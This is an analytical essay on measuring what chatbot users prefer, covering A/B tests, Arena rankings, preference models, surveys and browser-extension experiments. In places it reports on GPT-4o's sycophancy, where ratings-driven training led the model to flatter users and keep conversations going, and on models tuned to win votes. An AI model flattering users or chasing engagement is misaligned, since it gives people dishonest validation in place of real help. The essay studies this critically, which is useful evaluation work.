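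Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add, in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that OpenAI had tested several candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred the winner's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The winner was known internally as HH. Neither account gives the size of the advantage.

Neither account suggests that the randomisation went wrong. The users in the test probably did prefer HH, and HH probably did bring them back more often. OpenAI's mistake was to treat these results as proof that the model served people well. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls their weak business plan brilliant,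 but wish a month later that the chatbot had been honest.

Training had the same weakness as testing. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Nie, Guan and colleagues found one reason such data reward flattery. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so training on those ratings rewards pleasantries. Users also tend not to rate clarifying questions, which favours a model that gives a long answer straight away.

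There is a case for trusting the A/B test, because the people who complained about HH were OpenAI's most vocal users, not a random sample, and no public survey shows that most users would have rejected the update after thinking it over. Some people later complained that GPT-5, which was less validating, was cold. OpenAI also relied on its own written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so the withdrawal was partly a judgement about how a chatbot ought to behave. The episode does show that a model can get favourable ratings and bring users back daily while behaving in ways the company itself considers harmful. To find out what users wanted on reflection, OpenAI could have asked a random sample from each test group, some weeks later, whether the advice had been good for them.

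### Ratings, retention or benefit

Ratings are the quickest outcome to collect and the most direct measure of how people feel about an answer. They suit narrow questions, such as whether people prefer a shorter summary. They are poor at detecting errors users can't see and leave out people who gave up before the answer arrived.

Retention includes those people, and it reflects speed, reliability and the rest of the service. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return for that reason, but they also return out of habit, loneliness or dependence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest than after other messages. This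 is a correlation, but it suggests that a company that picks variants by length of use will tend to pick ones that encourage romance.

A very useful answer can reduce use. Someone whose tax question is settled in one message doesn't need to come back the next day, while someone who got a vague answer does.

Companies use short-term measures because they can't wait years for each decision, but a measure can stop predicting well once teams aim at it. An expert at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without improving day-60 activity. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question would have a similar effect, and the team that checked HH's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going.

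Long-term benefit matters most and is the hardest to measure. For some tasks a company can check it directly, such as by seeing whether the code ran or the user had to ask again. For advice it would have to ask people later, which introduces a new bias because the people who answer are mostly those who stayed. If a variant drives its unhappiest users away, its follow-up scores will look better than they should. The company therefore needs to contact people who have left and report how many in each group replied.

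Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with a million users per group, that is about 700 people in each group. If a new variant went badly for all of them and changed nothing for anyone else, average satisfaction would fall by at most 0.07 points, about the size of the standard error. Even very large tests therefore need separate measures for rare harms.

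In response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try models early. Volunteers can spot problems, but they choose to take part, so their approval would be weaker evidence about ordinary users than the results of a randomised test.

### The cost of assigning worse service

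Every experiment gives some people a variant that turns out to be worse. The loss from a permanent 1% slice can be modest. In the three-in-ten example, it was far smaller than the loss from a router that had stopped sending people to a better variant.

The usual defence of randomising is that nobody knows in advance which version is better. On this view, using a router that has never been tested in a randomised experiment is itself an experiment on everyone, without a comparison group. The defence is strong when the company would be willing to offer either variant to anyone. It doesn't apply to Bing's deliberately worse results, or to the Facebook users who had fewer protections against clickbait for two years. Those tests produced some of the best evidence that quality matters in the long run, but they did so by giving a worse service to people who probably didn't know they were taking part.

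Companies can learn nearly as much with less harm to users. They can randomise improvements, such as giving some free users a stronger model, instead of making the service worse for some subscribers. They can also exclude sensitive conversations from the experiment, since a person in distress shouldn't be randomly assigned a weaker model. The experiment then provides no evidence about those conversations, and the company should say so when it reports the results. If a company suspects that a variant encourages dependence, even a small test puts participants at risk, so expert testers should check the variant before any users see it.

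A platform can run a randomised experiment unusually easily when it retires a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu for everyone on the same day. It could have let a random half of the people still choosing the model keep it for another month. Comparing the two groups would have shown how many people moved to GPT-5.2, how many left ChatGPT, and whether those who moved were content with the replacement a few weeks later. Nobody would have lost the model earlier than planned, but OpenAI would have had to pay to run it for longer, and any safety concerns about the model might have ruled out the extension.

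## Blind votes, surveys and paid choices

An A/B test gives each user one variant and records how they use it. Companies and outside researchers can also show the same person several alternatives and ask which one they prefer. The menu, the default and the paywall then don't affect the answer, so it can come close to the person's actual preference. But people make this choice outside ordinary use, and its meaning depends on who agreed to take part and whether they had anything to lose.

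### How Arena scores models

The best-known source of such choices is Arena, a free public website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a question, and two randomly chosen models answer it side by side. The site names the models only after the visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. Visitors therefore can't choose which models they compare or vote for a model because of its name.

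A model's raw win rate would still mislead, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the votes between them. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against an opponent that scores 1,300, and model B wins 75% against one that scores 1,100. A's score is then about 1,370 and B's about 1,291, so A ranks higher despite its lower win rate. Arena's software finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once, so it can rank two models even if no one has compared them directly.

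A model that wins 90% of the time with half the voters and 10% with the other half wins 50% overall, the same as a model that everyone finds average. A single score can't distinguish the two, even though a company would have good reason to keep the divisive model as an option and little reason to keep the average one.

### A choice model with varying tastes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much tastes differ. They used 128,317 English-language votes on 105 models, which Arena collected in mid-2024 and mid-2025. Their model gives each answer a value V to the user who reads it:

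V = β·x + γ·z + δ − w·L(s)

The list x describes thirteen features of the answer's style, such as its length and whether it has tables, emoji or links. The list z holds three facts about the model that wrote the answer, including whether it reasons before replying. δ is whatever else makes that model more or less popular. Another AI model gives the answer an accuracy score s from 0 to 10. L(s) is what the average user loses by getting an answer with that score instead of a perfect one.

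The tastes β and γ, and the weight w on accuracy, differ from user to user and change with the prompt. Someone who usually likes detail may want one sentence today. If the user doesn't reject both answers, the chance of a vote for A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A))

The unit of V is the logit, and a lead of one logit means winning 73% of the time.

This is the choice model from the vending-machine example, with e^V as the attraction score, but each person now has their own scores. When a variant disappears, its users therefore no longer have to move to the others in proportion to popularity. People who chose a reasoning variant because they like reasoning will mostly move to another reasoning variant.

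### What accuracy and style are worth

Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mainly by separating bad answers from acceptable ones. If two answers come from the same model and have the same style, the average user picks one scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but picks a 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. If two answers are equally accurate, one that is a standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, so extra length can improve an answer's chance of winning more than the last three points of accuracy do.

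Users disagree more than the averages suggest. An answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the one without the table. Emoji also help slightly on average, although 46% of users dislike them. Users disagree less about length, and only 9% prefer shorter answers.

Reasoning models show the same pattern. When accuracy and style are equal, the average user is roughly indifferent to whether a model reasons before replying. But tastes vary enough that a user whose preference for reasoning is one standard deviation above average would pick the reasoning model about 65% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below average about 35%. A company that looked only at the average would miss these differences.

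The model also implies that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure is less certain because it depends on the assumption that nobody prefers wrong answers, and some of these users may have had good reason to disagree with the AI judge. Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI model grade a sample of the answers as poor, middling or good, and its grades matched the first judge's 81% of the time. But it gave the same grade to only 46% of the answers the first judge had graded middling.

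### The average favourite and each person's favourite

Fradkin and colleagues then asked what a company could gain by giving different people different models. They collected ten models' answers to 4,916 Arena prompts and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated range. The baseline was to give everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had the highest average value.

For 53% of the simulated users, the best single choice was a model other than the average favourite. Grok 4 came first for 16% of all simulated users, and DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B each came first for between 10% and 14%.

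A router that saw the prompt and all ten answers, but knew nothing about the user, had a 54% win rate against a baseline that always served Gemini 2.5 Pro. The router also chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for 61% of prompts, and each of these ties counts as half a win. A router that also knew the user's tastes had a 65% win rate. It served a different answer from the baseline in 71% of cases, and users preferred that answer 71% of the time, which gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.65. Its picks averaged 63 on a benchmark index where Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 70.

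Some of that gain comes from having ten answers to choose from, even if one model wrote them all. When the personalized router chose among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it still won 61% of the time. Using ten different models adds value mainly when the router is personalized. Without personalization, ten attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than one attempt by each of ten models.

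### Choosing before the answers exist

Generating ten answers to serve one is expensive, and the user may have to wait for the slowest one. Commercial routers normally pick the model before generating an answer. The table gives each router's predicted win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The columns use slightly different samples of prompts.

| What the router knows | Picks after seeing ten answers | Picks before any answer exists |
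|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 54% | 50% |
| 40 of the user's past choices | Not tested | 53% |
| The prompt and 40 past choices | 60% | 54% |
| The prompt and the user's exact tastes | 65% | 56% |

A router that picks a model before seeing any answers has to predict how well each model will answer the prompt, and the same model can answer the same prompt well or badly. Fradkin and colleagues had nine of the models answer 497 prompts five times each. The value of one model's answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56 logits. The models' strengths on particular prompts, which a router tries to exploit, had a standard deviation of 0.54 logits. A single answer therefore reflects luck about as much as the model's suitability for the prompt.

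A router that sees the answers can serve the best one, whether or not luck made it the best. A router that picks a model before seeing any answers can't use luck, and the rest of the gain is hard to forecast. Even with the user's exact tastes, the forecasts captured only 41% of the gain available from choosing after generation. A rule that used each model's average over four real answers to the same prompt captured 65%, so better forecasts could close some of the gap but not all.

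In February 2026 Arena released Max, a router that uses more than five million votes to pick a model for each prompt. It has far more data than Fradkin and colleagues' router and may forecast better. But their results suggest that Max would gain more from information about the user than from further analysis of the prompts.

A company may not need several models to serve different tastes. When Fradkin and colleagues added a few plain instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt, such as to prefer concise answers or tables, its predicted win rate against the same model without instructions was 68%. Choosing a model for the user and then instructing it raised this to 72%. This partly supports OpenAI's argument that controls for warmth and tone could replace GPT-4o, at least for people who liked its style. But links accounted for 42% of the gain from the instructions, and even a broken link raises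 an answer's score in the choice model. If links were worth nothing, the predicted win rate from instructions alone would be 61%.

### How far the votes can be trusted

The win rates for these routers are predictions from the choice model, since nobody voted on the routers themselves. The model was fairly good at predicting real votes that were not used to fit it, but it may be wrong about situations Arena's data don't contain.

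The larger uncertainty is whether tastes differ from person to person or whether each person's taste varies by occasion. Most votes in the data can't be linked to other votes by the same person, and the estimate treats every vote as separate. The 42% against tables could be a fixed group of people who never want them, or everyone could be against them 42% of the time. Learning from past choices would work well in the first case but hardly at all in the second. A platform with user accounts could check whether a person's choices in March predict their choices in June.

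The voters are also volunteers who came to a website for comparing models, and they may be more likely to vote when they see an answer they like. The models are old by late 2026 standards, so the shares for Grok 4 or GPT-4.1 don't apply to current products. Fradkin and colleagues present the method as the main contribution, and any platform could apply it to its own feedback. The researchers also leave out cost and delay, so the 65% is an upper limit on what that router could achieve in a real service.

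*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) adds cost to blind voting. A user sets a budget for the question, and several routers each recommend a model that fits it. The two most recommended models then answer anonymously. The site records price and delay but shows them only after the vote, so the budget limits the options without affecting which answer the user likes. One drawback is that a router that picks a model no other router picked will rarely get that model into the final pair. If the model is left out, the router receives no score for that question, however good its choice was.

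### The dispute over Arena's rankings

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's rankings favoured a few large companies. They examined about two million battles involving 243 models and found that companies could privately test many unnamed versions of a model, then publish the score of only the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

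Reporting only the best of many scores inflates the result, even if the versions tested are identical. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 copies of one model would be about 14 points too high on average. Arena estimates the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points and says it disappears as new votes come in after release. An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%, which matters only for models that are nearly tied.

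Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains in a simulation, but their figures don't agree. The summary gives about 100 points for ten versions and the main text about 50 points for twenty, although more versions should give a larger gain. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. In a real test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. They did, but a company that can keep the better score still benefits from this noise.

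The gain from testing several versions can be larger and last longer if the versions really differ. Two candidate versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though their margins of error overlap slightly. Arena says that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true for a company choosing what to release. But the ranking then compares the best of one company's 27 attempts with another company's only attempt, so part of a high score may reflect how hard a company searched for what Arena's voters like.

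Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison was disappointed by Arena's reply to the paper. He thought the unpublished scores would help people see how well companies are doing at building useful models.

The complaint about sampling is that some models appear far more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. More battles make a score more precise but not higher, and Arena says that it reweights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. The stronger objection is that large companies get more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the test prompts, which they could use to train models that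 Arena's voters like. In one experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so it isn't direct evidence about human votes. If the effect does carry over, Arena has a feedback loop of its own, in which popular models appear more often and their developers get more data for making them popular.

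### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has accepted some of the criticism. The site, then called LMArena, at first planned to mark a score as provisional only if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that was tested anonymously and then released carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena also promises to publish a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, while the official list had 47.

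Arena has not adopted the two proposals that would do most to limit selection. Singh and colleagues proposed a published cap on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Under the current policy, a company can test multiple versions "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena shares the results of private tests only with that company. At least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models. Outsiders can now see which scores are still unsettled, but not how many versions a company tested beforehand.

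Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and it has counted those votes since May. They come from people in the middle of a conversation, often with longer and harder questions, so they are closer to real use than votes on a visitor's test question.

These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases, which is right for a ranking of models. For a platform, though, the second bias is useful evidence about demand, because it suggests that users who are switched to another company's model halfway through a conversation will like the answer less than if they had started with that model. It would be worth testing whether the same happens between two variants from one company, since routers and usage limits often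 switch people between variants.

### Surveys and described bundles

Blind votes can't measure how much people mind waiting or paying. Researchers can ask about both in a survey, which can also reach people who never had the variant. A survey could have shown how many subscribers knew that GPT-4o was still in the menu, which the logs don't record.

Direct questions about preference work less well. Almost everyone will say they want more accurate answers, because they give up nothing by saying so. People also struggle to compare variants they have never knowingly used, and those who answer a company's survey probably like the product more than those who ignore it.

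Conjoint analysis, a method from marketing research, makes people trade one feature against another. Each respondent reads descriptions of several pairs of bundles and picks one from each pair. One bundle might be a reasoning variant with a one-minute wait for $20 a month, and the other a fast variant with no wait for $15. The researcher varies the features at random, so the choices show how much each one matters. The analysis can use the same formula as Fradkin and colleagues' model, with price and delay in place of style.

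Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning adds 1.2 to a bundle's value, each minute of waiting subtracts 0.9 and each dollar of monthly price subtracts 0.06. Reasoning is worth 1.2/0.06 = $20 a month without a wait and (1.2 − 0.9)/0.06 = $5 with a one-minute wait. At equal prices, 77% of people would choose reasoning if it were instant, 57% if it took a minute and 35% if it took two. A conjoint study separates these effects, while daily-user figures like those reported for the GPT-5 router combine them.

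The survey's weakness is that people choose between descriptions. A respondent who has never waited two minutes for an answer may misjudge how annoying it is, and "more thorough" means different things to different people. Listing a feature also draws attention to it, so people may care about a usage limit they would never reach. Comparing the predictions with people's behavior after a real price change, such as the one for Fable 5 on Claude's Pro plan, would show how serious these errors are.

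### Paying people to go without

Researchers can give people's choices real consequences. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, asked people whether they would give up a free online service for a stated period in return for a stated sum, which varied at random. In some of the experiments, they carried out the choices of a few randomly selected participants, so someone who exaggerated how much they needed the service could miss out on money they would have been glad to take.

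Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to AI in a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They reported that American users of generative AI would need $98 on average to give it up for a month. Multiplying that by 82 million users and twelve months gives roughly the $97 billion in the title. The $98 figure predates GPT-5, and it is an average, so a few very attached users can raise it well above what a typical user would accept.

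The $98 is for generative AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure the value of one variant. Someone who would need $98 to give up all chatbots might accept $2 to lose GPT-4o if they could keep GPT-5.2. To measure a variant's value, a company would have to pay people to give up that variant while keeping the rest.

Suppose a company offers each of 1,000 users of a variant called Deep a random sum to give it up for a month. The results show that 60% would accept $5, but 8% would refuse even $50. The typical user would hardly miss Deep, but about 80 people would miss it badly. A usage share counts all 1,000 equally. Ranking variants by the total amount users would need to give them up can also reverse a ranking by usage. If 20 users would each need $40 to give up one variant and 300 would each need $1 to give up another, the totals are $800 and $300, although the second variant has fifteen times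 as many users.

People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. When a platform retires a model, the amount users would accept to give it up is the better measure, because they already have the model. The amount they would pay is more useful for pricing. Both amounts depend on income, so a wealthy casual user may name a higher sum than a poor user who relies on the model every day.

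### What the #keep4o posts show

The strongest public evidence of attachment to a model comes from people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts on X tagged #keep4o, from nine days around the GPT-5 launch. Two researchers read every post. About 13% described GPT-4o as part of the writer's work or routine, and 27% described an emotional bond with it. One user had named the chatbot and felt that it no longer existed without GPT-4o.

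Some of the anger was about losing the choice itself. Among the 31 posts that used the strongest language of compulsion, such as "forced", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The group is small, but the pattern fits the idea that people resist a change more when someone imposes it. These posts are weak evidence about the two models' answers, because their writers might have moved to GPT-5 willingly if OpenAI had left GPT-4o in the menu.

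Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for eight months and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 and continued afterwards. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and found that 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only about 2% of all posts with clear content were mainly about alternatives to move to.

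These posts are good evidence of how strongly some people care about the model, because they kept campaigning for half a year, even after it was gone. Blind votes would miss most of this, because a voter on Arena doesn't know which model is answering and has no shared history with it. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o was the best single model for at most 2% of users. The simulation used the November 2024 version and included no memories or named companions, so it can't show how many people would grieve for the model.

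The posts can't show how many people felt this way. Wu's 61,846 posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, and Lai's came from 381. If 100 people each post once about work and ten people each post 50 times about companionship, 83% of the posts will be about companionship, but only 9% of the people will have written them. Wu's percentages are shares of posts, so they can be skewed in the same way.

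A small number of accounts also doesn't prove that few people cared. Journalists' estimates of how many people chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026 ranged from about 100,000 to 800,000. Even if every one of the 6,270 accounts belonged to a different GPT-4o user, they would be 6% of the lower figure and less than 1% of the higher one. Most users of any product never post about it, and those who stayed silent may have been indifferent or just as upset.

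Petitions have similar limits. Signing is free and takes a minute, people who never used the model can sign, and opponents can't sign against the request. If the organisers remove duplicates, the count is a rough minimum for the number of people who support the request. It can't be turned into a share of users because it has no denominator.

OpenAI knew who was choosing GPT-4o, so it could have measured both how many people were attached to the model and how strongly. In January 2026 it could have picked a random sample of them and offered each person a random sum of money to give the model up a month early. The share who refused each sum would have shown how many people were as attached as the campaigners, including those who never posted.

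## Experiments run without the platform's help

A platform can split its users into random groups without their doing anything. Outsiders can get a similar result with more effort by recruiting a service's users and paying some of them to change a setting, or asking them to install a browser extension, a small program that can record and alter the web pages a person visits. The best example comes from web search, where Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and its users may prefer it or may never have tried anything else.

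### Paying Google users to try Bing

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited US adults in spring 2024 through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used and read their browser history, so the researchers knew their habits from before the experiment. Participants earned $25 for completing two surveys two weeks apart and keeping the extension for two months. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom had been using Google.

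The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. The survey showed people how to change their search engine, and they did it themselves rather than having the extension do it.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked which engine people wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
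| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose freely | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

### Inattention, mistaken beliefs and preference

Taken alone, the Active Choice result suggests that nearly everyone on Google wants to use it. Only 1.2% of these users switched to Bing, about two people in a group of 149. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably still under 5%.

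The Switch Bonus group made the same free choice, but after using Bing for two weeks. Among Google users offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the money stopped. In an exit survey, 66% of the people who chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. Many people who pick Google when asked are therefore comparing a search engine they know with one they are guessing about.

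The final figures split every 100 Google users roughly into four groups. Two or three choose Bing as soon as someone asks. About 20 more choose it only after being paid to try it, which suggests that they had underrated it. Another 18 stay on Bing if nobody asks them again, probably through inattention. The other 60 return to Google or never leave it. The exit survey supports the figure for inattention. Of the Default Change users still on Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, which is about 17 of the 40 who stay.

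The split is rough because 81% of people accepted the two-day offer, more than switched for two weeks, and the extra people who tried Bing may account for part of the gap between 22% and 40%. The remaining 60% are not all informed supporters of Google, since 19% of people turned down the two-day offer and so had no trial. Some of the people who changed their minds may also have formed a habit, as 57% of those who chose to stay with Bing said they had got used to it.

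Allcott and colleagues fitted a demand model to these results. It implies that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, and that users value the effort of changing the setting at less than a cent. In the model, Bing's market share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew what Bing was like. Google's large share is therefore mostly due to users' preferences.

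Many of those preferences are weak. An offer of $1 moved 31% of a group's searches to Bing for two weeks, and $10 moved 64%. At $25, about a quarter of searches still went to Google.

People who had already left the dominant engine were better informed. When the researchers asked Bing users to choose an engine, 14% switched to Google, and a paid trial of Google did not raise its share further. These groups had only about 30 people each, but the result makes sense because most Bing users have probably used Google. Similarly, ChatGPT subscribers who have left the default variant have used it, while many people on the default have nothing to compare it with.

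The researchers also simulated what would happen if every browser started with Bing. Bing would gain 39 points of market share, but users would lose the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many would stay on an engine they strongly disliked. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points with almost no loss to users. A chat company could do the same with a new variant by making it the default for two weeks and then asking people which one they want.

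### Rearranging a results page

An extension can also change what a page shows. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built one called Powermeter to estimate the performative power of search engines, meaning how far they can change what users do. It ran for five months on the browsers of 85 volunteers. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google, the extension hid the page, picked one of seven layouts at random and showed the page within about 40 milliseconds. One layout was Google's own, and the others swapped two of the top three results, hid ads or shopping boxes, or combined these changes.

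Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. In every layout, the first result got the most clicks on average, so a click log from any one layout would have made that layout's ranking look right. Relevance still mattered, because Google's own top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there.

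The researchers recruited the volunteers personally or by email, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. However, the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the UK, so the result is less likely to be due to chance or an unrepresentative sample.

The method would be harder to use on a chatbot's menu. Each volunteer supplied more than 500 clicks, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber may go months without using the menu. An extension that shuffled the order of the models would collect very few choices per person, so changing the default is more promising.

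### Social media feeds and AI summaries

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change which posts people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts each platform sent and passed them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. Each of 9,386 people got either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives. One of these favoured political posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

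On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of rival parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small change. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) had used the same approach on X alone, with 1,256 people for ten days.

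Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension in the six-month study, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout didn't differ between the groups, so the comparison between them is fair. But the results describe people willing to keep a research extension on their computers, and 62% of this sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

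The closest test of an AI feature is by Agarwal and Sen (2026), who studied the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. They had no access to Google's own experiments, so they used a browser extension, as they explained in Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. The extension hid the summaries from a random group for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked 0.62 ordinary results per search without one and 0.37 with one, according to PPC Land. The summaries did not improve people's experience of searching. The researchers also sent a third random group to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, so outsiders have already moved people at random from one AI product to another.

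Extensions can also imitate the retirement of a product. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers, who bought similar products without searching any harder. But some shoppers preferred the hidden brands, and Farronato and colleagues estimate that removing them lowered consumer welfare by 5.5%. A company that looked only at shoppers' searches and purchases could miss this loss. Users who move smoothly from a retired model to its successor may likewise be worse off.

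### A switching experiment for chatbots

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like the Bing one on chatbot variants, though most of its design would carry over. Researchers would recruit people who already pay for a plan that includes two variants, Fast and Deep, and record which one each person uses for two weeks. They would then pay everyone the same amount to use each variant for two weeks, in random order. People would need to try both because some may never have knowingly used either, whereas Google users needed to try only Bing. Finally, the researchers would show people how to set the menu, ask which variant they want, and keep recording for two months.

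Payments after the trial should not depend on the user's choice. If Deep uses more of their credits or allowance, the researchers should cover the difference so that the choice measures preference. If the researchers leave the platform's own terms in place for another random group, that group's choices measure demand under those terms.

Randomising the order shows how much people favour whichever variant they used last. Suppose Deep is chosen by 60% of people who used it last and 44% of people who used Fast last. If being used last helps both variants equally, the underlying preference for Deep is 52%, which is close to even. If everyone had used Deep last, the analyst would have reported 60%.

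Two more random groups would let researchers separate the effects of unfamiliarity and inattention, as in search. One group would get the question without a trial, to measure how much unfamiliarity keeps people from choosing Deep. The researchers would move the other group to Deep and never ask again, to measure how many people stay through inattention.

For a share near 50%, the number of people needed for a margin of 5 points either way is

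n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384

or about 400. (The same formula gives 2.2 points for 2,021 people, which is the margin that Ipsos (2026) reported for a US survey of that size on AI use.) To estimate the difference between two groups with a 5-point margin, the researchers would need about 770 people in each. They would also have to recruit extra people to allow for losses. The search experiment analysed 62% of those who installed its extension and the social media study 55%, so finishing with 400 people would take roughly 650 to 730 installations.

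A random sample of 400 is too small to study rare preferences. If about 2% of ChatGPT's subscribers were choosing GPT-4o each day in January 2026, the sample would have included about eight such users. Researchers interested in people strongly attached to a model would have to recruit them separately.

A free choice also doesn't show how strongly someone feels. To measure that, *PRISM-X* (2026) had participants talk with four models and bid for a week's subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random and sold the subscription at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. A bid couldn't change the price, so people had no reason to bid more or less than access was worth to them.

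### Phone apps, terms of service and rerouting

Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, so the search experiment covered only desktop computers. Someone assigned to Deep in a browser might do half their chatting on a phone, where the researchers can't see which variant they use. Asking people to stay in the browser would solve this but make the trial less like ordinary use.

Participants may also use other AI services. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, respondents used about two of the seven listed AI systems on average. Someone assigned to Fast could take hard questions to another company's chatbot and would then miss Deep less than someone who had only one service.

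An extension that operates the menu or changes answers might break a service's terms, and participants could lose paid accounts and saved conversations. Piccardi and colleagues reordered feeds on X without the company's permission. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes an extension that replaces content on Reddit pages and stops participants' votes and comments on the replacement content from reaching Reddit. This protects other Reddit users, but the company might still object.

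It is safer to have participants change the setting themselves, as Allcott and colleagues did. The extension would then only need to record the variant's name and the time of each message, not the conversation. Recording chat pages is already practical. *Join the study*, from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, asks volunteers to install, for ten days, an extension that copies pages from ChatGPT and Gemini.

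Hidden rerouting is a harder problem, because assigning a menu setting doesn't guarantee which model answers. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a study of product recommendations, could not identify the model behind a chat interface used without logging in, because the provider doesn't disclose it. Outside tests can help identify the model, but they are sometimes wrong. Without knowing which model answered, the experiment can still fairly compare Fast and Deep as the company sells them, including fallbacks and safety rerouting, but it can't attribute the difference to the models.

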